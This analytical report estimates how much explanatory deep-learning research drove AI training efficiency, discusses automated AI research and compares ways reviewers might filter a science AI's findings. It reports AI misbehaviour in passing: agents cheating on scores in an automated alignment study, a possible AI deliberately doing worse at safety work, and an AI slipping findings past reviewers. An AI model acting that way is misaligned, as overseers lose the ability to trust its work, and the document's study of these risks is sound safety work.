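The table ranks the gains by approximate size. "Explanation first" means researchers derived the method from a measured law or a theory of training. "Trial first" means the method worked before anyone had a good explanation. "Unrelated" means it came from engineering or work on data. The last column shows whether each origin is documented or a matter of judgement.

| Change | Estimated gain | Origin | Basis |
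|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 at 2023 budgets | Trial first | Judgement |
| Better training text | 3 to 12 | Unrelated | Judgement |
| Chinchilla split | 2 to 3.7 | Explanation first | Documented |
| Mixture of experts | 2 or more | Unrelated | Judgement |
| Normalizing each block's input | 1.87 | Trial first | Documented |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 | Trial first | Judgement |
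| Better tokens | 1.6 | Unrelated | Judgement |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | 1.44 | Unrelated | Judgement |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.1 to 1.4 | Explanation first | Documented |
| Controlling the size of the weights | Up to 1.4 | Explanation first | Documented |
| Separate settings for each type of weight, transferred from a small model | 1.3 | Explanation first | Documented |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17 | Trial first | Judgement |
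| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 | Trial first | Judgement |
| Methods from grokking research | None shown in pretraining | Explanation first | Documented |

The figures come from different experiments at different scales, so the ranking is rough and the gains can't be multiplied together.

The Chinchilla correction is the only gain in the 3,360-fold total that clearly came from an explanation. It accounts for 1.9 of the 11.7 doublings, or 16 percent. If developers had not followed Kaplan and colleagues' earlier law exactly, and so saved only a factor of two, the share falls to about 9 percent. Some of the gain also undid a mistake in that law, which came from the same field. Muon and the work on weight size came later and together would add less than one doubling, if their gains can be combined at all.

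A reasonable estimate is that research explaining neural network training directly produced about a tenth to a sixth of AI's efficiency progress up to 2023. The share depends mostly on how one classifies the Transformer. It would be near 90 percent if the Transformer's designers were reasoning from a theory of how networks learn. That figure seems too generous, because nobody predicted the Transformer's better scaling exponent from theory, and researchers were still measuring that exponent years later.

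### What FLOP counts leave out

Deep learning science probably contributed more than this share suggests, because counting FLOPs misses some of its benefits. The researchers who compared data with recipes gave this as a reason not to dismiss work on recipes, which in their view mainly helped by making larger runs possible. As models, clusters and runs grow, gradients can blow up or vanish and chips can run out of memory. Much of the research on recipes removed these obstacles. A method that prevents a large run from failing can be worth far more than one that makes a small run 10 percent cheaper, but it may show no gain in a small ablation.

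Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which save little computation but make training more reliable. Efficiency estimates also leave out the tuning trials that hyperparameter transfer lets developers run with little computation. Scaling laws may also have encouraged developers to pay for larger runs by predicting the gains. If so, they contributed to the million-fold growth in computation, which no efficiency estimate includes.

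Counting operations also misses much ordinary engineering. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of these, 13 perform mathematically equivalent calculations more efficiently, for example by dividing a model across many chips. They save time or memory but reduce the number of operations little or not at all. Only two of the 36 are studies of scaling laws.

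One of Gundlach's co-authors wrote in reply to Millidge's essay that many specific inventions have led to many specific differences in ability, and that these are hard to measure in the same units.

### Gains that small experiments can't show

Totals like 3,360 are hard to interpret because the gain grows with the compute budget. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400-fold if budgets grow as they did historically, but 155-fold if the budget is held at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from using the same few inventions at larger scales.

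The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year over LSTMs but stays at 2-fold over ordinary Transformers. Forethought cites two studies that cast doubt on this constant 2-fold advantage. One found a 7-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs at $10^{22}$ FLOPs and the other a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain increased with the compute budget.

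The estimated gain also depends on which model's training budget is held fixed. By Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, a Transformer would need about 360 times less computation to match an LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, but an LSTM would need about 3,600 times more to match a Transformer trained with that amount. The second figure is larger because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. Both figures are rough, since small changes in the fitted exponents alter them considerably.

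Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse to researchers than it would prove in a large run. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps in a large run could do worse than the old one at small scale, while other methods help less as the compute budget grows. Ho's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and not at large scale. Forethought cites a paper that found that data filtering helps at small budgets and becomes harmful at large ones.

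Yet many important inventions came from modest experiments. Barnett added up the computation behind the experiments in each innovation's original paper and found that about half of the 36 innovations needed no more computation than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight NVIDIA H100 chips. These figures leave out failed attempts, earlier research and later tests at scale, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers with less computation might have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the requirement rose about 2.5-fold a year.

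The two largest scale-dependent gains are at opposite ends of Barnett's list. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs on a single machine with eight chips. The Chinchilla study took about $1.05 \times 10^{23}$, roughly 2,600 times as much, and that figure can't include training Chinchilla itself, which took $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ by the $6ND$ rule. The difference makes sense, because the Transformer already beats the LSTM several-fold at tiny compute budgets, while the two ways of splitting a budget perform almost equally well up to about $10^{20}$ FLOPs. A small experiment would have revealed the Transformer's gain, though not how large it would become, and would have missed Chinchilla's almost entirely. This limits how much anyone can learn by testing a finding on small networks before releasing it.

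## What an AI doing this research would tend to find

An AI that studies neural network training will make the most progress on questions where it can quickly tell whether an idea worked. It can train a small network and measure its loss within minutes, and Barnett's figures suggest that modest experiments are enough to find many useful methods. Few safety questions can be answered so easily. An automated researcher might therefore produce many more efficiency gains than safety results, even if nobody asked it to.

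### Judging research by number, by experiment or by argument

In his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. In the areas he calls "number go up", they check whether a precise measurement improved. His standard example is the loss of a model that predicts internet text, which is also how researchers measure most efficiency gains in this field. In normal science, people ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. Further experiments or proofs settle most disagreements. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to persist. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science, despite its great conceptual leap, because physicists could test its predictions.

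The difference matters because a developer can train an AI directly on a good measure, or keep adjusting the AI until its score improves. Without a good measure, the AI may write research that appeals to its reviewers' biases, cheat on the test, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess.

Research on neural network training is partly "number go up" and partly normal science. An AI could find by trial and error that splitting a compute budget better or equalizing a gradient's singular values lowers the loss for a given amount of computation. Explaining why these changes work is normal science. For example, under µP, signals should stay the same size as a network gets wider, and a coordinate check tests whether they do.

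Carlsmith thinks that much safety research is normal science too. Experiments have shown that language models fine-tuned to write insecure code start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Some of this research has a numerical measure, such as how often a model flatters its users. But it takes conceptual work to decide which dangers to look for and whether a set of test results amounts to a good argument that a system is safe.

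Mistakes also do less harm in efficiency research. A developer can try again if a bad idea ruins a training run, but may not get a second attempt after wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. Carlsmith adds that an AI working against its developers might deliberately do worse in some fields than in others. Safety would be easier to neglect than efficiency, where poor work shows up in the loss.

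### Automated search for cheaper training

Google researchers found the optimizer Lion, published in 2023, by automated search. The search started with AdamW written as a short program, made random changes to it and kept the versions that trained small networks best. The researchers then simplified the winner by hand. Lion moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set only by the sign of an average of recent gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse's theory gives nearly the same update if the size of a change is measured by its largest entry, but the search didn't use any theory.

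Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) replaces the random changes with suggestions from language models, while an automatic test still scores each program. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do a matrix multiplication that Gemini models rely on, which cut their training time by about 1 percent.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The speed-up depends on how slow the original code was, and it isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because code can run faster while doing the same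 arithmetic.

Better training data may be just as easy to search for. The September 2026 comparison of data and recipes, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast, cites Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. He noted that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could simply test, by training models on different text and comparing them. Progress on data might then speed up a lot once AI does the research. However, most of the collections in that comparison were selected from the same scrape of the web, and selecting from a fixed supply can only improve the data so much.

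All these searches can produce false gains. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the top scorer will look more than two and a half standard deviations better than it is. A poorly tuned baseline adds to the problem, as it did when researchers compared new optimizers with AdamW. An AI limited to small runs would also miss scale-dependent gains like the Chinchilla correction unless it extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of several sizes. The easiest improvements to find would be modest changes to the training recipe that save 10 to 40 percent.

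### Safety problems with a score

Automated researchers can also do well on safety work when someone gives them a score to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project in an Anthropic fellowship programme in which AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

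| Failure | What the model does wrong | Test the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | A new family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for advantage | New text-adventure games |
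| Deception | States what it knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Writes differently about different groups | New occupations and scenes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | Cases under a different regulation |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the score instead of doing the task | Games that set reward against ethics |
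| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received its scores. The agents could read one another's results. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

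On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 60, 40 and 10 percent of three gaps, the ordinary average is 37 percent but the geometric mean is 29 percent, and it drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Agents therefore couldn't do well by improving only one benchmark, a strategy that failed to generalize when Chen and colleagues tried it.

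The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better in almost every automated audit, in which another AI tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. General ability fell more than the study's headline claim suggests. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost ability did not flag these drops because it could reliably detect only losses of about 11 to 13 points.

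Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and passed it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. But 30 new runs that began from the human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, so the human ideas helped the agents little.

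An earlier Anthropic project gave similar results. Agents worked on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its supervisor. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

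These studies are good evidence that automated research can help with more than efficiency. They also show how much depends on the people who supply the score. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark. New or rare failures have no benchmark, and harder ones may appear only during days of independent work, so each test would take much longer. Chen and colleagues warn that such long tests could make safety improve more slowly than capability. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent simply re-ran the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

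### What the companies report about their own research

AI companies say that AI now does a large share of their research, but outsiders can't check most of their figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

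Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude does not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

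Both companies say that people still choose the goals. Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. An AI judge preferred Claude's suggested next step to the researcher's in 64 percent of them in April 2026, up from 51 percent for Anthropic's best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic selected only poor human choices, the result shows that Claude has improved but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

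### An AI that knows nothing about people

None of these results comes from a human-free science AI. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's agents all learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The search that found Lion used no information about people, but it could only modify programs and compare their scores. It does show that a better optimizer can be found without knowledge of people.

Carlsmith points out that an AI with no exposure to human psychology would need very different pretraining from the usual kind on internet text. He agrees that safety research involves more dangerous subjects than narrower sciences do. But he thinks the extra risk of using ordinary models for this research is worth taking, since their training will have covered those subjects anyway.

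It is unclear how good a researcher a human-free AI would be. In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues' agents closed 29.4 percent of the gap when they had the literature survey and 20.7 percent when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run. The agents had presumably learned much of the literature in training, so an AI that had never read it would probably do even worse.

A human-free AI could still run small training experiments on synthetic data or scientific measurements, comparing optimizers, weight decay values and network widths. It would be badly placed to improve the training text for language models, because people write most of that text. In the Dwarkesh Podcast comparison, better text gave larger gains than better recipes. The AI's efficiency findings would therefore mostly concern architectures, optimizers and training settings.

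The AI would lose more on the safety side. Most of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied involve a user's beliefs, private information or prejudice, so understanding them requires knowing about people. The AI could still look for better forecasts of the loss, signs that a network has stopped memorizing, and descriptions of the algorithm a small network has learned. Its overseers could encourage this work by rewarding accurate predictions about new training runs instead of lower losses. The work would still lead to efficiency gains, because the formula that best predicts a model's loss also gives the best way to split a training budget.

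The AI also could not judge what people would do with a finding. It could measure a method's compute-equivalent gain in its own experiments, but it would not know whether developers already use the method, how large their budgets are or whether regulators would find a forecast useful. An AI that knew only the equations could not have predicted that Bernstein and Newhouse's paper would lead to Muon within weeks, which happened partly because they sent it to someone who was running a speed contest.

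Human overseers, or another AI that knows about people, would have to make this judgement. The judgement is largely conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because they have to decide before anyone can see how people use the finding. People would struggle to keep up with the volume. Anthropic's system for reviewing its agents' activity flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 reach a person, according to Mint. A second AI could read everything, but it would need the kind of model of people that the science AI was meant to do without. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about an AI fitting its answers to its judges would then apply to the decision to release a finding, though not to the experiments behind it.

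## Ways to filter a science AI's findings, tested on the five cases

A reviewer could filter a science AI's findings by releasing those that help safety work and withholding those that make stronger systems cheaper to train. This rule works well for findings that do only one of these things, but most useful findings about training do both, so the reviewer would have to both release and withhold them.

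Reviewers could then try to release the part of the finding that safety researchers need and withhold the part that developers would use. A finding is separable if the safety part barely helps a reader who knows the published literature find a cheaper training recipe. It is inseparable if a competent reader can work out the recipe from the safety part with some algebra or a few small experiments. A separable finding can become inseparable when someone publishes the missing step.

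Nobody seems to have tried such a filter on real findings about training. Unless a source is cited, the assessments below are inferences from the five cases and calculations with their published formulas. They also assume the AI isn't trying to get findings past its reviewers, because every filter here would be weaker against one that was.

### What a forecast gives away

It can be hard to tell whether a finding is separable, as scaling laws show. In the Chinchilla formula, the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give both the recipe and the forecast. The recipe is that the best model size grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, where $C$ is the compute budget, and the forecast is the lowest loss that budget can reach, $L = E + KC^{-\kappa}$. But the forecast uses only the combination $\kappa = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, and many pairs of exponents have the same $\kappa$, so $\kappa$ alone does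 not determine the recipe.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\kappa$ | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | $C^{0.51}$ |
| 0.244 | 0.661 | 0.178 | $C^{0.73}$ |

The upper row is the refitted law, and the lower row uses the growth rate that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. With suitable values of $A$ and $B$, the two laws give the same forecast at every budget. Reviewers could therefore publish $E$, $K$ and $\kappa$, and nobody could calculate the best split from them.

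The published forecast would still help developers, because anyone training on the same text could compare their own loss with it. By the refitted formula, GPT-3's loss would have been slightly above the forecast for its budget. OpenAI would have learned that a method worth 1.6 times the computation existed, and changing the number of tokens per parameter would have been an obvious thing to try. The forecast also covers only models with the best split between parameters and tokens. A safety team that wants to predict the loss of a small model overtrained on 94 tokens per parameter needs all five constants, and anyone who has those can work out the best split.

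### Choosing the questions

Reviewers could filter before research begins by letting the AI study only questions they expect to have harmless answers. This works well for optimizers, since a ban on looking for better ones would have kept the AI from finding Muon, with very little loss to safety research.

In the other cases, the reviewers would probably have approved the wrong questions. "How will the loss fall as the budget grows?" is a forecasting question, but its answer includes the best split of that budget between model size and data. A careful safety researcher should ask "Can a small network stand in for a large one?", but the answer is the µP table. The two questions about grokking sound equally harmless. Nanda asked what algorithm a trained network had learned, and the answer has given developers almost nothing. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob asked why generalization is slow, and arrived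 at Muon's update.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a version of this filter for human researchers, in which organizations would register their research plans with an authority that would screen them in advance. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that the later effects of research are hard to predict.

Even research on fully trained networks can help make AI more capable. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post that collects the views of several researchers, reports that two papers on improving AI capabilities took a core motivation from Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a Transformer that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The post found very few other capability gains from such work.

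One contributor to the post, Stephen Casper, argues that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nanda similarly argues that choosing what to research matters more than rules about publishing it. For a science AI, this advice favours choosing its questions carefully over filtering its findings later, because a finding that was never made can't leak. The major drawback is that a list of questions strict enough to exclude the best split and the µP table would also exclude the forecasts and the faithful small experiments.

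### Restricting the form of the answer

Reviewers could let the AI study anything but release its findings only as short answers. Recipes for more efficient training could still get through, because they are short too. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possible recipes, so four answers can pick one out of $2^4 = 16$, and ten can pick one out of 1,024.

Suppose a developer planning a run of GPT-3's size in 2021 wants to know how many tokens to use per parameter. The developer lists 16 ratios from 1 to 1,000, each about 1.6 times the one before. The best ratio is about 19 by the refitted formula, and the nearest on the list is 16.

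| Question about the best ratio on the list | Answer | Ratios still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 40 or more? | No | 1 to 25 |
| Is it 6.3 or more? | Yes | 6.3, 10, 16, 25 |
| Is it 16 or more? | Yes | 16, 25 |
| Is it 25 or more? | No | 16 |

Using 16 instead of 19 wastes less than 1 percent of the computation. Using the four answers instead of OpenAI's actual split would have saved about $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, slightly more than Barnett's estimate for all the experiments behind the Chinchilla study.

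The µP table is only a little longer. Suppose that, for each of three groups of weights, the learning rate can stay fixed or fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ or $1/n$, and the starting variance can stay fixed or fall as $1/n$ or $1/n^2$. Suppose also that attention scores can be divided by $\sqrt{d}$ or by $d$. There are then $27 \times 27 \times 2 = 1{,}458$ possible tables, and 11 yes-or-no answers are enough to find the right one. Scher makes the general point that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and therefore hard to secure.

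The argument holds only if the right recipe is already on the developer's list. A developer who listed 16 optimizers in 2023 might well have left out the one that equalizes the gradient's singular values, and answers about the 16 would not have revealed it. Short answers also protect long recipes, which take many answers to get. At four answers per setting, the 79 settings that Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned would take 316 answers, and a collection of training text would take vastly more. So the restriction protects new ideas and long recipes better than it protects choices among known options, such as the Chinchilla correction and the µP table.

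The AI could instead release a bound, such as "no run on this text with GPT-3's budget will reach a loss below 1.99". A regulator could use that, but it is one point on the forecast curve and leaks the same information as the curve. Loosening the bound to 1.90 would leak less, but by the refitted formula, reaching a loss of 1.90 takes about 65 times GPT-3's computation, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about the run in question.

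Requiring a checkable proof protects reviewers from false claims, because a computer can verify the proof however persuasive the AI is. It doesn't keep a useful finding from developers, because they use the statement being proved, and the proof has to include that statement. For example, Yang and Hu's theorem shows that µP is the only rule of its kind that lets every layer learn features, so anyone who reads the theorem has the rule, even without the proof.

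### Measuring the effect on training cost

Perhaps the most natural filter is to test the finding. Reviewers would train networks with and without it, calculate the compute-equivalent gain, and hold back the finding if the gain exceeds some limit, say 1.2.

This test would have passed the Chinchilla correction as harmless. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs the old and new splits differ in loss by about 0.01, according to the refitted formula, which is no more than the difference Liu and colleagues saw when they changed only the random seed of a small model. Measuring the 2.3-fold gain at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs directly would take a lot of computation, because each run would occupy a chip sustaining $10^{15}$ operations a second for about 150 days. Gundlach and colleagues warn that such transformative improvements are hard to identify before someone commits a lot of computation. They add that limits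 on large runs make these gains harder to discover and exploit, so a science AI confined to small networks would at least find fewer of them.

Reviewers could fit curves to runs of several sizes and extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues did this and got the wrong exponent, partly because their warmup was too long for their small models.

µP would pass for a simpler reason. Its rules relate one width to another, so at the width where the researcher tuned the settings they change nothing, and the measured gain is exactly 1. Tests at larger widths would show a gain, but they would still miss the trial runs saved, which don't count toward $C$.

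The test can also err in the other direction. Separate settings for each type of weight gave a factor of 2.3 on a small model but about 1.3 on a large one. Grokfast cut the steps needed for one arithmetic task 13.6-fold but has shown no gain in pretraining. Whether Muon passed a limit of 1.2 would have depended on how well the reviewers tuned AdamW.

A limit applied to each finding separately also lets small gains through. Twelve gains of a factor of 1.1 would multiply to 3.1 if they combined fully, about a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated. Reviewers would need to track the combined gain, which they would have to measure by training networks with all the released findings at once.

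An explanation poses a more basic problem because it gives reviewers nothing to run. Before Muon existed, a reviewer of Bernstein and Newhouse's paper would have had to invent it to measure the paper's effect on training cost. A thorough review would therefore produce the recipe it was meant to hold back, and the reviewers would have to keep that recipe secret.

Measurement works as a filter for methods that act on a finished model. A reviewer can score a detector on how many hidden backdoors it finds, and separately check whether using it makes the model better at anything else. If only the detection score rises, there is a good case for releasing the detector.

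### Limiting who sees the finding

Reviewers can also keep a finding intact but limit who sees it. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends that if interpretability work might make AI much more capable, only a few trusted people and organizations see it at first. Less risky work could be posted on a forum where many readers care about alignment, released as a public preprint, or submitted to a conference.

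µP suits this filter fairly well. A safety group could use the rules privately to make networks of different widths comparable, then publish only what it learned, such as the width at which a model starts to deceive users. It would have to leave out its settings. If a paper gave learning rates of 0.001 at width 256 and 0.0000625 at width 4,096, any reader could see that both the rates and the widths differ by a factor of 16. But without the settings, nobody outside the group could repeat the experiment, and other researchers would have to take the result on trust.

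A scaling law's constants could be kept private in the same way while regulators received forecasts for particular planned runs. But a developer who saw several forecasts for different model sizes and amounts of text could estimate the constants by fitting the formula to them.

A single leak can end secrecy, because a published insight is practically impossible to withdraw, and one as short as the Chinchilla result can be repeated in a sentence. Scher thinks that corporate security is unlikely to hold against a well-resourced state. Sharing findings only with trusted readers is also a problem, since many of the people best placed to use findings about training for safety are employed by companies that train the largest models. Even a finding that few people see can be put to use, as Muon took only one well-placed reader of Bernstein and Newhouse's paper.

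One contributor to the forum post is more pessimistic about how things will develop. He argues that detecting deception reliably will require a far better understanding of networks than exists today, and that this understanding would carry a high risk of large capability gains. He wants researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and habits of secrecy before they need them, because organizations had few ways to share sensitive results safely.

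### Delaying release until the safety use is ready

Delaying a finding's release gives safety researchers a head start. Reviewers would hold the finding until its safety use is ready, then release all of it. For a scaling law, that could mean waiting until regulators and developers have prepared tests for the larger models whose performance it predicts.

The head start is limited. If the computation needed for a given performance falls threefold a year, a finding with a gain of $g$ is equivalent to $\ln g/\ln 3$ years of ordinary progress, or about three months for a gain of 1.3, eight months for 2 and fourteen months for 3.7. Holding back a twofold gain therefore leaves developers at most about eight months behind where they would have been, and less if they find it themselves. This limit holds however long the reviewers wait.

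The delay also needs an end point, and several of the cases have none. Safety researchers will need faithful small experiments for as long as they study large models, so µP's safety use has no end date. Muon has hardly any safety use to wait for, so delaying it would mean withholding it permanently. DyT can't be held back until its safety use is finished, because its use in interpretability can't begin until developers have trained models with it.

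### How the filters do on the five cases

The table summarizes these judgements. "Works" means a filter would withhold most of the saving and let through most of the safety value.

| Case | Choosing questions | Restricting the form | Measuring the gain | Limiting access | Delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | Fails: the forecasting question yields the best split | Partly works: a forecast hides the split, but four answers reveal it | Fails in small runs, where the gain is 1.1 | Partly works: regulators get forecasts, insiders keep the constants | Partly works: others can prepare tests first |
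| Hyperparameter transfer | Fails: comparing sizes requires the rules | Fails: about 11 answers give the whole table | Fails at the tuning width, where the gain is 1 | Partly works: the group publishes results without settings | Fails: the safety use has no end date |
| Optimizers | Works: little safety value is lost | Partly works: protects an idea nobody has listed | Fails for theory, works for a finished optimizer | Fragile: one reader built Muon | No safety use to wait for |
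| Normalization and weight decay | Partly works: explaining an old method saved nothing, but the effective learning rate suggests better schedules | Partly works: corrected explanations can pass | Catches gains of 1.3 or more if reviewers tune the baseline | Partly works for forecasts of the loss | Fails for DyT, which developers must have first |
| Grokking | Mostly works: ask what a network has learned, not how to speed it up | Works for warning signs | Flags useful and useless methods alike | Needed only for theories of the delay | Needed only for theories of the delay |

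No filter works in all five cases. Filters do worst on scaling laws and hyperparameter transfer, the two cases with the clearest safety value. Optimizers are easy to filter mainly because filtering them out loses little safety value.

Combining filters helps somewhat. Reviewers could rule out optimizer research, keep scaling constants inside a small group, and release only forecasts and results, but the group would still hold valuable secrets.

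Averages can also make a filter look better than it is. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* points out that a small number of decisions account for most of the impact, so five harmless releases are poor evidence that a sixth, more important one will be harmless. In the 3,360-fold total estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer contributed 8.5 of the 11.7 doublings, so a filter that stopped everything else would still have let most of the gain through.

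### Findings that need no recipe

The case for filtering is strongest for findings that overseers can use for safety without learning how to train anything more cheaply. The clearest example is a warning sign, such as a measure inside a network that shows when it has stopped memorizing and learned a general rule. If the AI found such a measure, an overseer would need only its value, or even just a yes or no. A developer might use the measure to decide when to end a run, but a language model trained at the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters never goes through the long memorizing phase that makes the signal valuable for networks trained on arithmetic.

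The same goes for many results about what a finished network does. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* rates techniques for detecting concepts inside a network as less risky than foundational insights, which can change how people design and train networks. It rates further examples of a known kind of circuit as very low risk.

A negative result about an explanation is usually safe to release, but one about a recipe in use gives developers a strong hint about how to improve it. When Santurkar and colleagues disproved the old explanation of batch normalization, the correction saved no computation. If an AI had announced only that Kaplan and colleagues' split was wrong at large budgets, developers would have tried more text and found the better split.

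Impossibility proofs need the same care, because some would help only safety researchers and others also help developers make training more efficient. If the AI proved that no test on networks below some width can show whether a larger one will deceive its users, safety researchers would know not to trust such tests, and developers would gain nothing. Safety researchers can also use the proof that scaling the weights of a normalized layer leaves its output unchanged, because it means the size of those weights can't show whether the layer has learned something simple. But differentiating the same equation gives the effective learning rate, which several of the efficiency gains of 2026 rely on.

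A filter could therefore, with little risk, let through detectors, readings from inside networks, failed explanations and some proofs. These would help people notice trouble in a particular model, but they wouldn't amount to the general theory of training that Simon and colleagues hope for. These findings may also not stay safe to release. The forum post suggests that interpretability probably helps capabilities in proportion to how much it helps alignment. If so, spillover has been scarce so far only because the tools aren't yet good enough to help anyone much.

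### Gains that are small, or that others would find anyway

If research explaining training has produced only about a tenth to a sixth of efficiency progress, a filter would slow that progress only a little and might greatly hinder safety researchers. One contributor to the forum post thinks researchers should publish almost all interpretability research and that capability spillover is far down the list of concerns.

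This argument is fairly strong for an AI that works at about the level of today's researchers. Four separate lines of work arrived at the update behind Muon between 2015 and 2025, and withholding any one of them would have made little difference once the others were published. Most of the remaining gains from explanations are below a factor of 1.5, which is less than five months of progress at a rate of threefold per year.

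Even if others would eventually make the same finding as a science AI, it could take them years. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake went uncorrected for about two years, although every developer of a large model had reason to find it. The spectral update was published nine years before anyone set training records with it. The argument that others would make a finding anyway also weakens as the AI gets better. If a science AI were several years ahead of human researchers, people would not be close to making the same findings, and the size of past gains would be a poor guide to the size of future ones. Filtering would matter most then, but reviewers would also be least able to tell what a finding could lead to.

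### Limiting efficiency research by agreement or law

Some people who worry about efficiency research want governments to restrict it, whoever does it. Many proposals for controlling AI set a ceiling on training computation, because governments can count chips and FLOPs more easily than they can measure what a model can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A ceiling would have to keep falling to stay effective, and eventually people could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Ceilings would stop working if one consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

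*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that includes both kinds of limit. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOPs and requires approval for runs above $10^{22}$. If training became three times as efficient each year, the upper limit would have to fall to $10^{22}$ within about four years to keep the same models out of reach, or within a little over a year if the annual gain were sixtyfold.

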